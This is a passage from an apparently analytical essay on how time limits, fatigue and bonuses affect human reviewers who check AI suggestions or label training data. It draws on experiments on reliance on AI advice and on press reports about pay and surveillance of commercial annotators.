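People also relied more on the AI when hurried. On a scale where 0 means keeping one's earlier estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's, the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). This measure counts any change from the earlier estimate as reliance, even a move away from the AI's estimate, so less consistent guesses could inflate it. In a separate analysis that accounts for direction, people also gave the AI's estimate more weight under the countdown.

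The worst outcome was a correct judgement that became wrong after bad advice, where "correct" meant being on the right side of a 25% threshold used in genetic testing. This happened in 7% of cases with or without the countdown. The average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but there were only 19 such cases in each condition. The difference is about 1.4 times its standard error, so it is weak evidence that hurrying makes such mistakes more serious.

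Researchers disagree about how generally time pressure increases reliance on AI. *Offloading Score* (2026) treats the effect as established enough to use it to test a new measure of reliance, with one-hour and four-hour limits on coding tasks. Rosbach and colleagues, however, cite studies in which people relied on automation less when time was short.

Extra time also doesn't always improve accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who read the most persuasive AI explanations took much longer to decide, but explanations did not make anyone more accurate, and they increased reliance largely on wrong predictions. A minimum viewing time could have the same effects if reviewers spend it reading the model's argument rather than the item.

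### When short limits do little harm

Short time limits have worked well in some crowd labelling without AI advice. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) asked workers to judge whether documents were relevant to a topic, and compared their answers with those of experts. Limiting the time reduced the cost and improved the judgements, which were best with 25 to 30 seconds per document. A limit can keep people focused, but *Cognitive Exoskeleton* (2025) notes that time pressure can also cause anxiety and errors.

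*Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (2016) went much further, using a slideshow too fast for anyone to label every item correctly. An algorithm then modelled the workers' mistakes to infer the intended labels. This made labelling about ten times as fast for checking images, judging sentiment and detecting topics, and about six times as fast for judging whether words were similar.

These were mostly yes-or-no judgements that people could make at a glance. The workers also saw no suggested answer, so they were less likely to all make the same mistake when they hurried. If five hurried people are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time.

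A vote is less likely to help when the voters can see a wrong label. In the student-prediction experiment, people with 10 seconds accepted just over half of the deliberately wrong predictions. When most people make the same mistake, voting amplifies it, as it did with the cancerous cells. An employer who wants to use very short limits should probably hide the model's label.

### Long sessions and breaks

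Checking takes more effort as reviewers tire during the day. Suppose a check adds 2 pence to a reviewer's expected pay, and the reviewer values the effort it takes at 1 penny in the morning, rising by half a penny an hour. After two hours, checking is no longer worth the effort. If a break brought the effort back down to its morning level, one break every two hours would keep the reviewer checking all day. Shorter batches would achieve this only if each one ended with a rest or a change of task.

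The experiments on AI advice are too short to test the effects of fatigue. Sessions lasted about half an hour in Rastogi and colleagues' study and less than 40 minutes in Swaroop and colleagues'. In the alien task, the same people tended to over-rely throughout, but the average level of over-reliance may still have changed. The version with five-minute blocks had pauses between blocks, but no comparison group worked without pauses. A faster pace isn't clear evidence of fatigue either, since the greenhouse-gas reviewers sped up after only three tables, probably because of practice.

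An employer can measure fatigue by planting errors evenly through the day and comparing the share that reviewers catch in the first and last hours. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, the employer would need about 300 planted errors in each period, pooled across reviewers. Randomly assigning break schedules would then show whether rest helps.

### Timers in commercial work

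Commercial annotators work much longer days. Financial Express' *Meet Noida's ghost workers training the AI machine* describes an employee at Cogito Tech in India who draws and labels 2,800 to 3,000 boxes around company logos a day. Over eight hours, that is about one every 10 seconds. She completed 400 to 800 a day when she started, so her pace partly reflects skill.

Rating chatbot answers usually takes longer because the rater may have to check sources. But raters of Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, sometimes had as little as three minutes per answer, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*.

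Recent accounts suggest that time limits often tighten during a project. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) summarises an essay by the Yale researcher Julián Posada, who cites the journalist Josh Dzieza's interviews with more than 30 platform workers. Almost all described growing demands, less time per task and falling pay. One designer labelled videos for Meta at $21 an hour until the project ended. Days later, the same work reappeared under another name at $16 an hour.

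The contractor who told bianet that a client had cut the time per task also said the project's workforce tripled at about the same time. Her billed hours fell from 20 a week to a total of three in her last two weeks, and nobody paid her for waiting. Her account is anonymous, and bianet names neither the intermediary nor the client. People who talk to journalists about their working conditions may also have had worse experiences than most.

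Some of these complaints have led to lawsuits. Scale AI, which owns Outlier, and its co-defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses. According to Infobae, they deny breaking the law and say the workers were independent contractors. A judge had given the settlement preliminary approval but had not issued a final ruling by 17 November 2026. Mercor faces a separate lawsuit over claims that it monitors contractors' screens and deducts hours before paying them.

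Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that the software is meant to ensure that people work during the hours they bill and don't use AI to critique AI, which a Mercor spokeswoman said some contractors had done.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* relays a 404 Media report on internal guidelines that list unusually fast work as a possible sign of AI use. Mercor, which supplied some of the contractors, replied that it bans the use of language models and removes people once it has confirmed a violation. If the work also has a time limit, a contractor may lose pay for working slowly and come under suspicion for working quickly.

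### What a bonus can do under a timer

A bonus can still help under a batch limit, because reviewers can move time from easy labels to doubtful ones. Under a strict limit per item, it helps only until reviewers use all the time they have. On the curve above, a reviewer with 10 seconds catches at most 48% of errors. At that rate, if 5% of items carry a planted error and each one caught earns 50 pence, the employer pays an average of 1.2 pence an item in bonuses. If the reviewer already uses all 10 seconds, doubling the bonus doubles that cost without catching more errors.

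If the client stops paying at the time limit but still pays for the time before it, a large enough bonus could in theory persuade reviewers to continue unpaid. In the earlier example, the client pays £24 an hour for at most 15 seconds per item. If there is always another item to do, a reviewer who spends 25 seconds on one loses 6.7 pence in earnings and raises the chance of catching an error from 58% to 67%. With planted errors on 5% of items, the bonus for catching one would have to be almost £15 to cover the loss. If the client withholds all pay for an item that runs over, the bonus would have to be about £37.

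The £15 bonus would cost the client an average of 49 pence an item. Paying for the extra 10 seconds would cost 6.7 pence.
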